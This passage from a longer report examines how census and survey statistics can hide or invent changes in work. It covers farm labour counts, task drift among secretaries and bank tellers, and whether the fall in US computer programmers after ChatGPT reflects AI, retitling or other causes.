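(The calculation for Carson is the roughest. It takes his whole deduction from farm labourers, though he assigned some of it to other industries, and it ignores some workers he moved into agriculture for 1920.)

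So farm labour probably did decline in the 1910s, but estimates of how much differ by a factor of more than two. When David Kaplan and Claire Casey updated the series in 1958, in the Census Bureau's *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950*, they acknowledged that other investigators had reached substantially different figures but kept Edwards's because they saw no convincing evidence that any other set was better. That is a reasonable way to maintain a series, but it gives little support to the 8% figure. Hooks, writing for the Women's Bureau in 1947, had been more cautious, leaving farm workers out of part of her comparison of 1910 with 1940 because she lacked comparable data.

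Without two counts of the same people under different rules, a statistician can only assume that the true trend was smooth and correct any figures that depart from it. The danger, Fabricant wrote, is that "our preconceptions will mold the figures with which we end up". A statistician who expected a smooth trend might also remove a sudden but real displacement of workers.

Although the bureau disavowed these figures, the 1910 census may have come closest to recording the farm work that women did. "Overcount" here means a count too high to compare with other censuses, not necessarily one higher than the number of women who worked. *Historical Statistics of the United States* judges that censuses before 1940 almost certainly missed many employed married women, and it leaves the 1910 responses unaltered so that researchers can decide for themselves. The 1910 count is still the wrong starting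 point for a trend, because the next census recorded much less of this work.

### From gainful worker to labour force

In 1940 the bureau changed the concept it measured as well as the instructions. Until then it had counted gainful workers, meaning people who reported a usual occupation, whether or not they were working at the time. From 1940 it counted the labour force, meaning people who were working or looking for work in a particular week (24 to 30 March that year).

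Gainful workers and the labour force overlap heavily but not completely. A retired farmer who still called himself a farmer could be counted as a gainful worker, though he was not in the labour force. A school-leaver looking for a first job was in the labour force but might have had no occupation to report in 1930. Farm helpers who worked only in summer were the largest difficulty. Fabricant cites an estimate that the 1930 census included about 1.2 million seasonal workers who were not working at the time, about 500,000 of them students. Carson told Fabricant he thought the figure was far too high.

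In 1940 the census counted anyone who did any work for pay or profit during the week as part of the labour force, but it left out people who helped on the family farm without pay if they worked only occasionally. The adjusted number of women farm labourers fell by 46% between 1930 and 1940, while the number of men fell by 10%. In earlier decades too, the count of women changed far more than the count of men when the rules changed. The Depression and real changes on farms may account for some of the difference, but the census figures cannot show how much.

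The bureau later measured the effect of one such change. In 1945 it tested a new questionnaire for its monthly household survey, the forerunner of the CPS. The old form recorded people by their activity, and many who mainly kept house or went to school never mentioned their other work. The new form asked them directly whether they had also worked or looked for work. Carson reports that the extra question raised the estimated labour force by about 2.5 million in April and 1.4 million in July. The effect was smaller in July because schools were closed and work had become many students' main activity.

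According to Fabricant, the July change added almost 600,000 unpaid family workers, many of them on farms. The 1940 census had found only about 1.5 million such workers nationwide. Because the bureau used both forms at the same time, it could attribute the difference to the question. Edwards had no such comparison for 1910 or 1920.

### The decline that survives

These uncertainties matter much less over a longer period. Fabricant tested the trend by excluding women and boys, which removes most of the people affected by the changing instructions. The table gives agriculture's share of all workers, calculated in different ways.

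| | 1870 | 1900 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, everyone aged 10 and over | 53% | 38% | 21% |
| Edwards, without his addition of unspecified labourers | 48% | 35% | 21% |
| Carson, everyone aged 10 and over | 50% | 37% | 22% |
| Edwards, men aged 16 and over | 57% | 40% | 25% |

The second row deals with the many workers whom the census before 1910 listed only as "labourers", with no industry. Edwards had to estimate how many of them worked on farms, and his estimate changes agriculture's 1870 share by five percentage points. All four versions still show that share falling by more than half in sixty years.

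The number of farm labourers also fell, though later than the share. In the adjusted series it drops by 32% between 1910 and 1940, then by 73% between 1940 and 1970, to about one million. The fall from 1910 to 1970 is 80% using Carson's 1910 figure and 84% using the uncorrected one. Counting only hired labourers, not unpaid family workers, still gives a fall of 70%. An error of a million people can create or erase a trend over ten years, but it is small compared with a loss of four million or more over sixty years.

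Machines were a large part of the reason. Tractors replaced horses and many of the people who worked with them, combine harvesters cut and threshed grain in one pass, and after the Second World War mechanical pickers took over much of the cotton harvest. The count fell fastest in the decades when these machines spread most widely. But factories and offices were also drawing people away from farms. Carson describes a long drift of rural women into other work, which sped up between 1917 and 1920. Some farmers bought machines because their workers had already left. The national counts show that farm labour shrank enormously, but separating these causes would take a comparison like the one between cities that converted to dial telephones early and those that converted late.

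More recent statistics have similar breaks. Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005*, which reprints Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, shows farm employment falling by a quarter in one year, from 3.28 million in 1999 to 2.46 million in 2000. According to a note under the table, figures from January 2000 onward are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, so the drop is poor evidence that 817,000 people left farming that year.

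## Secretaries and bank tellers: the same title, different work

Secretaries and bank tellers are clearer cases of task drift than the telephone operators who stayed on after dial telephones were introduced. Machines took over core tasks in both jobs while employers kept hiring under the same titles for decades.

For much of the twentieth century, a secretary took down letters in shorthand, typed them, and typed them again if the boss changed a sentence. The Census Bureau counted secretaries, typists and stenographers, who specialised in taking dictation, as one group. The group grew from 134,000 people in 1900 to 1.1 million in 1930 and 3.9 million in 1970, when it made up about 5% of the American workforce. Dictating machines reduced the need for shorthand, and word processors let secretaries correct a page without retyping it. As managers began to type their own letters, secretaries spent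 more of the day on diaries, travel, visitors and office administration.

Newspaper job advertisements record part of this shift. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, found that job titles centred on typing became rarer after word processing arrived, while titles that involved dealing with visitors or clients became more common. Their example is "assistant typist" giving way to "secretary receptionist". Both jobs were largely routine clerical work, but the advertisements for secretary receptionists mentioned less of it and more contact with people.

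The official name of the occupation also changed, from "stenographers, typists, and secretaries" in the 1970 census to "secretaries and administrative assistants" in the modern SOC. The new name reflects the spread of the title "administrative assistant", but it doesn't show when that happened. A secretary whose employer renames her an administrative assistant stays in the same occupation, so the count can stay the same even when both her title and her work change.

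### Splitting a change in work into two parts

Economists separate task drift from changes in the size of occupations with a simple decomposition. Let sⱼ be the share of all workers who are in occupation j, and aⱼ the share of their time that goes to some task, such as typing. If everyone works the same hours, the share of the economy's working time spent on typing is

A = Σ sⱼaⱼ

and its change over time is

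change in A = Σ (change in sⱼ) × aⱼ + Σ sⱼ × (change in aⱼ)

The first sum is the between-occupation part, which comes from some occupations growing and others shrinking. The second is the within-occupation part, which comes from people in the same occupation spending their time differently. The two add up exactly if aⱼ comes from the later date and sⱼ from the earlier one, or the reverse. Occupation counts contain information about the first sum only.

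Suppose secretaries are 5% of workers and typing falls from 50% to 20% of their time. In the last column, the number of secretaries also falls.

| | Before | After, no jobs cut | After, some jobs cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries as a share of workers | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Share of their time spent typing | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Their typing as a share of all work | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Fall in their typing labour | – | 60% | 68% |
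| Fall in the occupation's share | – | 0% | 20% |

If no secretaries' jobs are cut, typing's share of all work falls by 1.5 percentage points, entirely because secretaries spend less of their time typing. In a workforce of 100 million, that equals the full-time labour of 1.5 million people, yet the table of occupations shows 5 million secretaries at both dates. If some jobs are cut, typing's share falls by 1.7 points, but only 0.2 points of that come from there being fewer secretaries. A researcher who tracked only the number of secretaries would detect some decline in typing but badly underestimate it.

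Managers may have taken over some of the missing typing, so the calculation doesn't show that machines did all of it. If managers are 10% of workers and start spending 5% of their time typing, they add back half a percentage point of total work time. In that case, a third of the typing that secretaries stopped doing would have moved to managers.

### How much work changed inside occupations

Measuring the second sum requires descriptions of the same occupations at different dates. Atalay and colleagues took theirs from 7.8 million job advertisements published in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1950 and 2000. They counted words associated with five kinds of task (such as "bookkeeping" for routine cognitive work and "negotiate" for nonroutine interactive work) and used software to match each job title to an SOC occupation. They weighted the occupations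 by census employment shares. The results below are in mentions per 1,000 words of advertising.

| Kind of task | 1950 | Change to 2000 | Within occupations | Between occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 2.77 | +3.11 | +2.70 | +0.40 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 5.06 | +2.33 | +1.72 | +0.62 |
| Nonroutine manual | 0.91 | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Routine cognitive | 1.89 | −1.04 | −1.06 | +0.02 |
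| Routine manual | 0.97 | −0.91 | −0.78 | −0.14 |

Routine cognitive work, the category closest to a typist's work, fell by more than half, and changes in the size of occupations contributed nothing to the fall. Across all five kinds of task, 88% of the change took place within occupations. Atalay and colleagues found the same share when they repeated the calculation with individual job titles, so the change was not mainly a shift from one title to another within broad occupations.

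The work changed much more under some job titles than others. Mentions of routine cognitive tasks in advertisements for cashiers fell from 4.3 per 1,000 words in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, as shops installed bar-code scanners, and mentions of interactive tasks nearly doubled. Advertisements for real estate sales staff hardly changed, with 11.2 mentions of interactive tasks per 1,000 words in the 1950s and 11.1 in the 1990s. This is some reassurance that the method does not find drift in every job.

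Still, advertisements describe what employers want from new recruits, and how often they mention a task doesn't measure how many hours workers spend on it. If employers came to prefer words like "coordinate" for the same work, the method would record a change in tasks that never happened. The software that matched titles to occupations was also imprecise. On modern online advertisements that already had official codes, it picked the same detailed occupation only 36% of the time. Random mismatches make occupations look more alike than they are, which shrinks the between-occupation part. The result for job titles is the more convincing of the two because it depends less on the matching.

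West German evidence comes from workers themselves. Spitz-Oener (2008), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, describes four surveys between 1979 and 1999, each covering 23,000 to 28,000 people, with occupational titles that stayed constant throughout. Respondents reported which activities they performed. A worker who did two of four listed analytic activities would score 50 for analytic tasks. According to Atalay and colleagues, she calculated that nearly all of the change in task content happened within occupations. The article behind these slides, Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, adds that the changes were largest in occupations that computerised quickly. It also attributes about 36% of the rise in workers' education to changes in what occupations involved. (That figure is a share of the rise in education, so it doesn't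 conflict with the finding that nearly all the task change was internal.)

An index of this kind could easily understate drift. It counts a secretary as typing whether she types for an hour a day or all day, so the fall from 50% to 20% in the example above would not change her score. Some of the measured drift may also come from the surveys themselves. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013), in *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, warn that the questions about tasks are not readily comparable from one survey to the next. An average is also a poor guide to any one occupation, because German occupations differed substantially in how their task content changed, as Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of Within-Occupation Task Changes in Wage Development*.

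In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), Freeman, Ganguli and Handel compared US workers' descriptions of their jobs around 2005 and around 2015. They covered 371 occupations, which made up somewhat under 60% of employment at the first date and just over 60% at the second. On 222 of 244 questions, the change within occupations was larger than the change from employment shifting between them. Unlike Atalay and colleagues, they weighted both parts by first-year values, which leaves a small interaction term.

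Repetitive work is the most instructive case, because occupation counts alone would have shown it declining when it actually increased. Employment moved away from repetitive occupations, which by itself would have lowered the share of workers who spent much of their time making repetitive motions by 0.6 percentage points. But work within occupations became more repetitive, which added 1.3 points, and the overall share rose from 47.9% to 48.7%.

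Most of the changes were modest, despite the word "dominate" in the paper's title. The between-occupation part had little chance to be large, because occupations' shares of employment barely moved in those ten years. The correlation between an occupation's employment in 2005 and in 2015 was 0.983. The balance could look quite different over a decade in which one large occupation collapsed.

### Task lists that go out of date

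Freeman and colleagues drew their descriptions from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a Labor Department database of what each American occupation involves. Many AI exposure scores start from its task lists. Much of O*NET comes from questionnaires. Usually 20 to 40 workers in an occupation complete them, rating, for example, how important an activity is to their job on a scale from 1 to 5.

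The department's annual release updates the ratings for roughly a hundred occupations and carries over the older ratings for the other eight hundred, according to Freeman and colleagues. By 2019 the department had rated most occupations twice, some once and some three times, at irregular intervals. At that pace, a full round takes about nine years, and fewer than half of the occupations would get new ratings in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

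So a comparison of two successive releases would show no change in most occupations, even if the work had changed. In the remaining hundred, several years of change would appear at once. Freeman and colleagues dealt with this by using only occupations that workers had rated in both 2003–2008 and 2013–2018, which is why they excluded so many. Revisions of the older *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* also left many occupations untouched, and Atalay and colleagues conclude that the dictionary missed much of how work evolved.

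Many researchers avoid the problem by using a single edition for every year, but this forces the within-occupation part to be zero. In the example with some jobs cut, a researcher who kept typing at 50% of a secretary's time would report that secretaries' typing had fallen from 2.5% to 2.0% of all work, a 20% fall instead of the true 68%. An exposure score built on the same task list would still count typing that secretaries no longer did and would omit the scheduling that had replaced it. O*NET has a different gap for software developers, which affects the comparison with programmers in the next section.

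### AI inside the job

Direct evidence on AI is newer and much thinner. In *AI and the American Workforce*, her July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Palagashvili (2026) cites figures by Bonney and colleagues for American firms that use AI. About 44% of these firms used it to augment workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. More than 95% reported no change in total employment, so at least half of the firms that replaced tasks must have been among them.

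That is what task drift would look like from the employer's side. But a firm that hands one minor task to software and a firm that hands over half its clerical work count equally in the 10%, so the figures are a poor measure of how much work has moved. Palagashvili notes that household surveys can't fill the gap because they record a person's occupation, not how AI is changing the tasks in it. The Congressional Research Service points to the Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers what people in particular occupations do. But the Social Security Administration sponsors that survey to help decide disability claims, and it concentrates on the physical and cognitive demands of jobs.

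Other witnesses at the hearing agreed that AI was more likely to change tasks than to cause mass unemployment. The head of an Indianapolis workforce group testified that AI "is reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing", according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). This was informed opinion rather than measurement, and it described conditions a few years into AI's spread. The history of bank tellers shows how much can change after that stage.

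### Tellers after the cash machine

Before cash machines, customers had to see a teller to withdraw money, check a balance or move funds between accounts. According to the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology*, the machines first appeared in the United States in 1968 and could do all of this. Yet the number of tellers kept growing for decades.

| | Tellers |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 135,000 |
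| 1970 | 253,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2016 | about 504,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The first two figures come from the Census Bureau and the rest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with the 2016 figure inferred from its projections. The agencies' methods differ, but not enough to explain the doubling between 1970 and 2010.

The best-known explanation comes from the economist James Bessen, who argued in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that technology was moving workers into new jobs rather than replacing them entirely. In the version that ATM Marketplace reprinted, he reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. For every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988, there were therefore 143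 branches with 1,859 tellers in 2004. The number of tellers per branch fell by 35%, but the total fell by only 7%.

Those numbers suggest that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell slightly, whereas Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarises Bessen's national data as showing a steady or slightly rising number. Growth outside the cities, or in other years, could explain the difference. Either way, the total doesn't show that a typical urban branch had lost more than a third of its tellers.

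Bessen also describes the work that remained for tellers. Machines could not handle many of the needs of small businesses in particular, and tellers became part of what banks called the "relationship banking team". Tellers did shift towards selling and service, but the change is easy to exaggerate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current job description, *Tellers*, still begins with counting the cash drawer and accepting cheques. Tellers may recommend a loan or a savings certificate, but they refer interested customers to somebody else.

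Teller numbers fell later, and ATMs were not the main cause. A 2003 law helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, which also reports slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Teller numbers were already falling by 2017, so at least some of the early loss probably came from smaller staffs rather than closed branches. Branches have since been closing as well. The decline was hard to foresee. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online banking to reduce demand for tellers, but still projected a 1% rise in their number from 2010 to 2020. By 2016 the number had fallen by about 10%.

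### Adaptation or displacement

A secretary who stops typing and starts running an office has arguably adapted to a machine rather than lost work to it. The decomposition cannot show whether secretaries lost work, because it measures tasks and not what happened to the people who did them. That would depend on their hours, their pay and whether employers kept hiring.

Hours matter because the same split of time between tasks can fit very different working weeks. Suppose a secretary spends 20 of her 40 weekly hours typing, and typing then falls to 20% of her time. She might still work 40 hours, with 8 hours of typing and 32 of other work. Or she might type for 5 hours, do the same 20 hours of other work as before, and work only 25 hours in total. She is counted as one secretary in both cases, but in the second she has lost more than a third of her paid hours.

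The pay evidence from the German surveys suggests that workers adapted. The pay gap between women and men in West Germany narrowed by about 9 percentage points between 1979 and 1999, and Spitz-Oener attributes about half of the narrowing to differences in how women's and men's tasks changed. Women's analytic and interactive work increased relative to men's. But each survey used a new sample of people who had jobs at the time, so the data could not show what happened to a typist who left work altogether.

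Tellers' pay gives less support to the idea that the remaining work became more valuable. Their median pay in May 2025 was $43,030, 16% below the median for all occupations and slightly below that of customer service representatives. Loan officers, who do more of the selling, earned a median of $76,690. One year of data can't show whether tellers' pay rose or fell as their work changed, but it suggests that the move into "relationship banking" left them earning far less than the better-paid staff in the branch.

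The effect on hiring is harder to judge for the years of growth, because it depends on what banks would have done without cash machines. Bessen's figures imply that the machines reduced urban teller jobs by 7% if banks would otherwise have opened no new branches, and by 35% if they would have opened all of them anyway, with 20 tellers in each. Bessen argues that cheaper branches led banks to open more, which would put the loss somewhere in between.

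The recent evidence looks much more like displacement. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that since 2010 job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds and employment by nearly 30%. The Bureau's figures for 2010 and 2025 show a larger fall in employment, of 39%. The Bureau expects the number of tellers to fall by about 4,500 a year until 2035, with about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. With that much turnover, banks, like the telephone companies before them, could make the whole cut by leaving vacancies unfilled.

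## Computer programmers and software developers: a collapse or a change of title

In March 2025 the *Washington Post* reported, using CPS data, that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. Rogelberg (2025) repeated the figures for *Fortune* in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest*. There were more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, over 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom, and about half that peak by early 2025. The twelve-month average had fallen by 27.5% in about two years, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told the *Post* that the rise in programmers' unemployment looked "at least partly like an early, visible labor market effect of AI".

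Over the same period the number of software developers fell by only 0.3%, according to Vice, which also drew on the *Post*. AI tools write code for both groups, so it is surprising that the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter while the number of developers barely changed. Programmers may do the part of the work that AI does best. Many people may also have stopped calling themselves programmers.

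### One job, two occupations

On paper, developers design applications, and programmers turn the designs into code, test it and fix the faults. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* also says that the duties overlap in some businesses, where programmers may have to design programs too.

Suppose an insurer employs a man who asks the claims staff what a new online form should do, then writes the code for it and repairs it when it breaks. His work fits the descriptions of both programmer and developer. Under the highest-skill rule he should probably count as a developer, since design is the more skilled part. But if his wife tells a CPS interviewer that he is a computer programmer who writes programs, the person who codes her answer will very likely classify him as a programmer.

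In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, checked how often this might happen by looking at how people described their own duties in the 2018 American Community Survey. Some people whom the Census Bureau had coded as software developers wrote "write code", "programming" or even "computer programmer", and some coded as programmers wrote "developing software". Crane and Soto then trained a statistical model to identify answers that described programming. It picked out 73% of the programmers' answers and 28% of the developers', even though they had set it to ignore phrases like "software development". The sample had only 22 programmers and 101 developers, so the percentages are rough, but the two occupations clearly share a good deal of work.

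### Most of the decline came before AI

The table gives the number of full-time employees in the CPS, in thousands. It combines two matching *Employed full time* series, one for programmers and one for developers, from FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The developer series ends in 2019, after which the code list changed.

| | Programmers | Software developers | Together |
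|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689 | 707 | 1,396 |
| 2003 | 492 | 701 | 1,193 |
| 2010 | 429 | 973 | 1,402 |
| 2019 | 425 | 1,714 | 2,139 |
| 2021 | 387 | – | – |
| 2022 | 422 | – | – |
| 2024 | 325 | – | – |
| 2025 | 352 | – | – |

Programmers lost 267,000 full-time jobs between 2000 and 2022 and another 70,000 by 2025, so about four-fifths of the decline came before ChatGPT. More than half of it came in the three years after 2000, when the dot-com boom collapsed. GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, came out in October 2021, and the number of programmers rose the following year.

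That rise makes the later fall look steeper. The number of programmers fell by 23% from 2022 to 2024, but by 16% from 2021 to 2024. Still, the two-year fall was about as fast as anything in the dot-com bust, when the number fell by 22% between 2001 and 2003. Something did change after 2022, even if the long decline had other causes.

Retitling explains little of the loss of programmer jobs in the dot-com bust. The number of developers also fell slightly between 2000 and 2003, so the programmers who lost their jobs had not become developers. Over the next sixteen years, the number of programmers fell by only 67,000 while the number of developers grew by a million. Programmers' share of the two groups combined fell from 49% in 2000 to 20% in 2019. The change of title probably mattered most for new recruits, whom employers increasingly hired as developers or software engineers.

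### Employers count far fewer programmers

Crane and Soto put programmers at 0.288% of employment in the 2022 CPS, which is roughly 450,000 people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' page on programmers lists only 121,200 jobs in 2024, even though that count includes the self-employed, who hold about 6% of the jobs. The gap is just as large when both figures are for 2025.

| | Households, 2025 | Employers, May 2025 |
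|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 381,000 | 92,230 |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 1,687,890 |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | 6,711,000 | 5,260,110 |

The household, total and employer figures all come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The household figures for the two occupations are the labour force minus the unemployed, as given in *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The total is from *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population*.

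Households report 28% more computer and mathematical workers than employers do. If the gap were the same for programmers, the CPS would show about 118,000 of them, but it shows more than three times as many. The most likely reason is that people still call themselves programmers when their employers would report them as developers or something else. If so, employers would put about two-thirds of the programmers in the CPS in another occupation. These people can leave the occupation in the CPS without leaving their jobs, by answering "software engineer" the next time an interviewer asks.

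Employers' use of the category has also changed, apparently faster. A table from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives 271,200 programmers, which seems to be the national employer count for about 2016. The count for May 2025 is 66% lower. Over the same years, the number of full-time programmers in the CPS fell by only 13%. The 2018 revision of the SOC may account for some of the difference. A separate count based on self-reports, in Data USA's *Computer programmers*, fell by 30%, from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024.

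In the latest year, the two surveys even moved in opposite directions. The number of full-time programmers in the CPS rose by 8% between 2024 and 2025, while the count from the employer survey fell by 16% from its May 2024 level of 109,870, which Salary by Occupation reprints from the Bureau's tables.

The rise in the CPS amounts to only about eleven extra programmers in the monthly sample, and the 2025 average lacks October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. The OEWS employer data point to a steep fall that probably took several years, though the blog post *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* presents it as the loss of a single year. OEWS pools six half-yearly panels of employers, so the estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 have four panels in common. If all six count equally, the two new panels must have found about 53,000 fewer programmers than the two they replaced,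 which were three years older.

### Adding the titles together

If programmers had only changed title to developer, total employment in the two occupations would have stayed the same, but it fell by 5%. In 2022 the CPS showed about 2.16 million developers and 455,000 programmers. The number of programmers then fell by 27.5%, or 125,000, and the number of developers by 0.3%, or about 6,000. All 125,000 programmers may have become developers, but that alone would have raised the number of developers by nearly 6%. Since that number fell slightly, about as many other people must then have left developer jobs or never entered them.

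Combined employment in the two groups fell 5% over two years, which is not a collapse. By 2025 it had recovered to about 2.64 million, close to the 2022 total, although the categories may not match exactly. Still, three years without growth is a marked change for work that had been growing quickly for over a decade.

The employer survey shows a similar pattern over one year. The Bureau groups programmers and developers with software testers, web developers and web designers. Between May 2024 and May 2025, employers reported 39,000 fewer programmers, testers and web developers combined. They reported 2,000 more web designers and, if the blog post's figure of 2% is right, about 33,000 more software developers. The group's total stayed at roughly 2.15 million.

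The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the two occupations to keep diverging. In 2025 it projected that programmers would lose 7,200 jobs by 2034, partly because AI would automate repetitive coding and partly because some more skilled tasks would move to developers. The Bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that developers will gain 267,700 jobs, or 15.8%, over the same decade. The employer count of programmers has already fallen by more than twice the loss the Bureau projected for the full ten years. Task drift may be part of the reason, since programmers who now design software while AI writes the code should be counted as developers.

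### Crane and Soto's coders

Programmers can take up titles other than developer, such as database administrator, so Crane and Soto built a broader group that they call coders. It includes every CPS occupation with an O*NET score of at least 2.76 out of 5 for the importance of programming skill. Ten occupations qualified, accounting for 3.7% of employment, or about 5.8 million people. Programmers score 4.75. The combined category of web developers and computer scientists barely meets the cutoff, and a few small occupations, such as physicists, also qualify.

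Software developers, the largest occupation in the group, have no programming score in O*NET. Crane and Soto first estimated one from the list of tasks, which mostly covers planning, reports and meetings with clients and mentions coding only in passing. The resulting score of 2.28 was just above the score for people who help computer users with technical problems, and would have kept developers out of the group. Crane and Soto replaced it with a 4 because of the duties that developers had described in the Census survey. That decision looks right, but the need for it shows how much a gap in a task list could distort a measure of coding jobs.

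They then asked whether the number of coders grew more slowly after November 2022. Their regression, on monthly data from the start of 2015 to January 2026, was

log(coders) = a + b × after + c × time + d × (after × time) + error

where "after" equals 1 from November 2022 onwards. The coefficient c is the growth rate before ChatGPT, and d is the change in that rate afterwards. They scaled the CPS numbers to payroll totals, because total employment in the CPS has lagged behind payrolls since the pandemic. Coders had been growing by 4.9% a year, and the rate then fell by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1%.

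That slowdown could simply reflect bad years for the industries that employ coders. To find out, Crane and Soto split the growth of coders, g, into two parts:

g = Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ) + Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of coders who worked in industry i the month before, cᵢ is the growth in the number of coders in that industry, and gᵢ is the growth of the whole industry. The second sum is how fast the number of coders would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. The first sum is the rest of the growth, which comes from changes in those proportions.

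Their counterfactual, Z, is a running index of the second sum, except that they measured each industry's growth without its coders, so that a loss of coders would not drag down the yardstick:

Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ × (1 + Σ sᵢhᵢ)

where hᵢ is the growth of everyone else in industry i. Suppose 60% of coders work for software firms and 40% for banks. If other staff grow by 2% in software firms and 1% in banks, Z grows by 1.6%. If coders grow by only 0.5%, they have fallen 1.1 points short, and Crane and Soto would attribute the shortfall to something that affected coders in particular.

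The method assumes that an industry's mix of occupations stays the same as the industry grows or shrinks, unless something affects one occupation in particular. Crane and Soto call this a reasonable approximation and do not formally test it, but they try the method on older cases. For bank tellers after 1980, it shows a large loss specific to tellers, even though their number stayed flat. This result fits the history of the cash machine.

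Running the regression again with log(coders) − log(Z) on the left gives the last column of this table, in percentage points a year.

| | Growth before ChatGPT | Growth after | Change | Change after allowing for industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | 1.0 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Industries with over 10% coders | 6.1 | −0.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9 | 1.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

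Industry conditions explain only about 0.7 points of the slowdown. Over three years, from a base of 5.8 million, the remaining 3.2 points come to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that never appeared. The number of coders was still growing, and Crane and Soto warn against reading the shortfall as 500,000 people out of work, because most would have found jobs in other occupations, some of which may now use their coding skills.

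The size of the estimate depends on who counts as a coder. The slowdown is 2.8 points with a group about 25% smaller, but 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant with one 25% larger. The larger group adds engineers, as well as managers of computer and information systems, who had missed the cut-off by a hundredth of a point. If firms have been promoting or retitling coders as managers, the original group would show a loss that partly disappears in the larger one. This is only a possibility, because the added engineers may matter just as much. Leaving out software developers raises the slowdown to 4.2 points, as one would expect if some of the other coders had moved into the developer title.

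Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, looks at developers alone and is more optimistic. He counts a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. That month's figure probably overstates the trend, since the CPS average for 2025 was 2.25 million. Bessen argues that jobs have grown because demand for software has grown faster than productivity. Real software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer grew by 3.9% a year until 2022 and has grown by 6.0% a year since.

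Bessen's figures are easier to reconcile with a slowdown than his title suggests. If output keeps growing at 9.3% a year, a rise in productivity growth from 3.9% to 6.0% cuts growth in the number of developers from about 5.4% a year to 3.3%. He also measures productivity as output per developer, so programmers who take the developer title lower measured productivity.

### What else happened in 2022

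Around the time ChatGPT was released, the job market for coders was also changing for reasons other than AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Employment at software publishers grew by 10.4% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then stopped growing. Job openings for developers on Indeed, a recruitment site, fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, probably too early for AI to be the main reason. By 2025 employment in the industries that rely most on coders was about what it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, which looks like a correction after a hiring spree.

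Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, which hurt firms that depended on cheap borrowing. In principle the counterfactual deals with both problems, because a firm that hired too many people or ran short of cash should cut its other staff too. But the counterfactual fails if firms had hired too many coders in particular. Dropping the pandemic months from the data barely changes the result (3.0 points), but that can't rule out a later correction.

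Payroll data give another reason to doubt the estimate. In the industries with the most coders, total employment grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic, but after ChatGPT's release it shrank by 1% a year, a slowdown of nearly 5 percentage points. Growth in Crane and Soto's counterfactual for these industries, which relies on the CPS, slowed by less than 3 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the payroll totals include coders and the counterfactual excludes them. But if the CPS understates how badly these industries did, the estimate overstates how much of the slowdown in coder employment is specific to coders.

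A change in tax law is harder to dismiss. From 2022, American firms had to deduct domestic research spending over five years instead of all at once. Developers' salaries usually count as research spending, so the change raised the cost of employing coders but not their colleagues. The counterfactual can't remove such an effect. Crane and Soto cite one study that found a drop in research spending and another that found no drop in firms' own research. They are somewhat reassured by the 3.0-point slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

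The method also cannot separate jobs lost to offshoring from jobs lost to AI. When Crane and Soto applied it to data entry clerks, it showed a loss specific to that occupation from the 1990s, and they suggest that firms may have sent those jobs abroad. A firm that moved its coding to India while keeping its American sales staff would produce the same pattern as a firm that replaced coders with AI. They leave open whether offshore coders are gaining or losing work.

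The evidence from timing is mixed. A statistical test for breaks in the series finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, which fits the tax change and the end of the pandemic boom better than AI. But the gap between coders and the counterfactual widened noticeably only in mid-2024, two years after those shocks, when AI coding tools were much better. Crane and Soto suspect that the test does not distinguish the end of the pandemic from the arrival of ChatGPT. The late widening is probably the paper's best evidence for an effect of AI, though it comes from a noisy monthly sample.

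### Developers on the payroll

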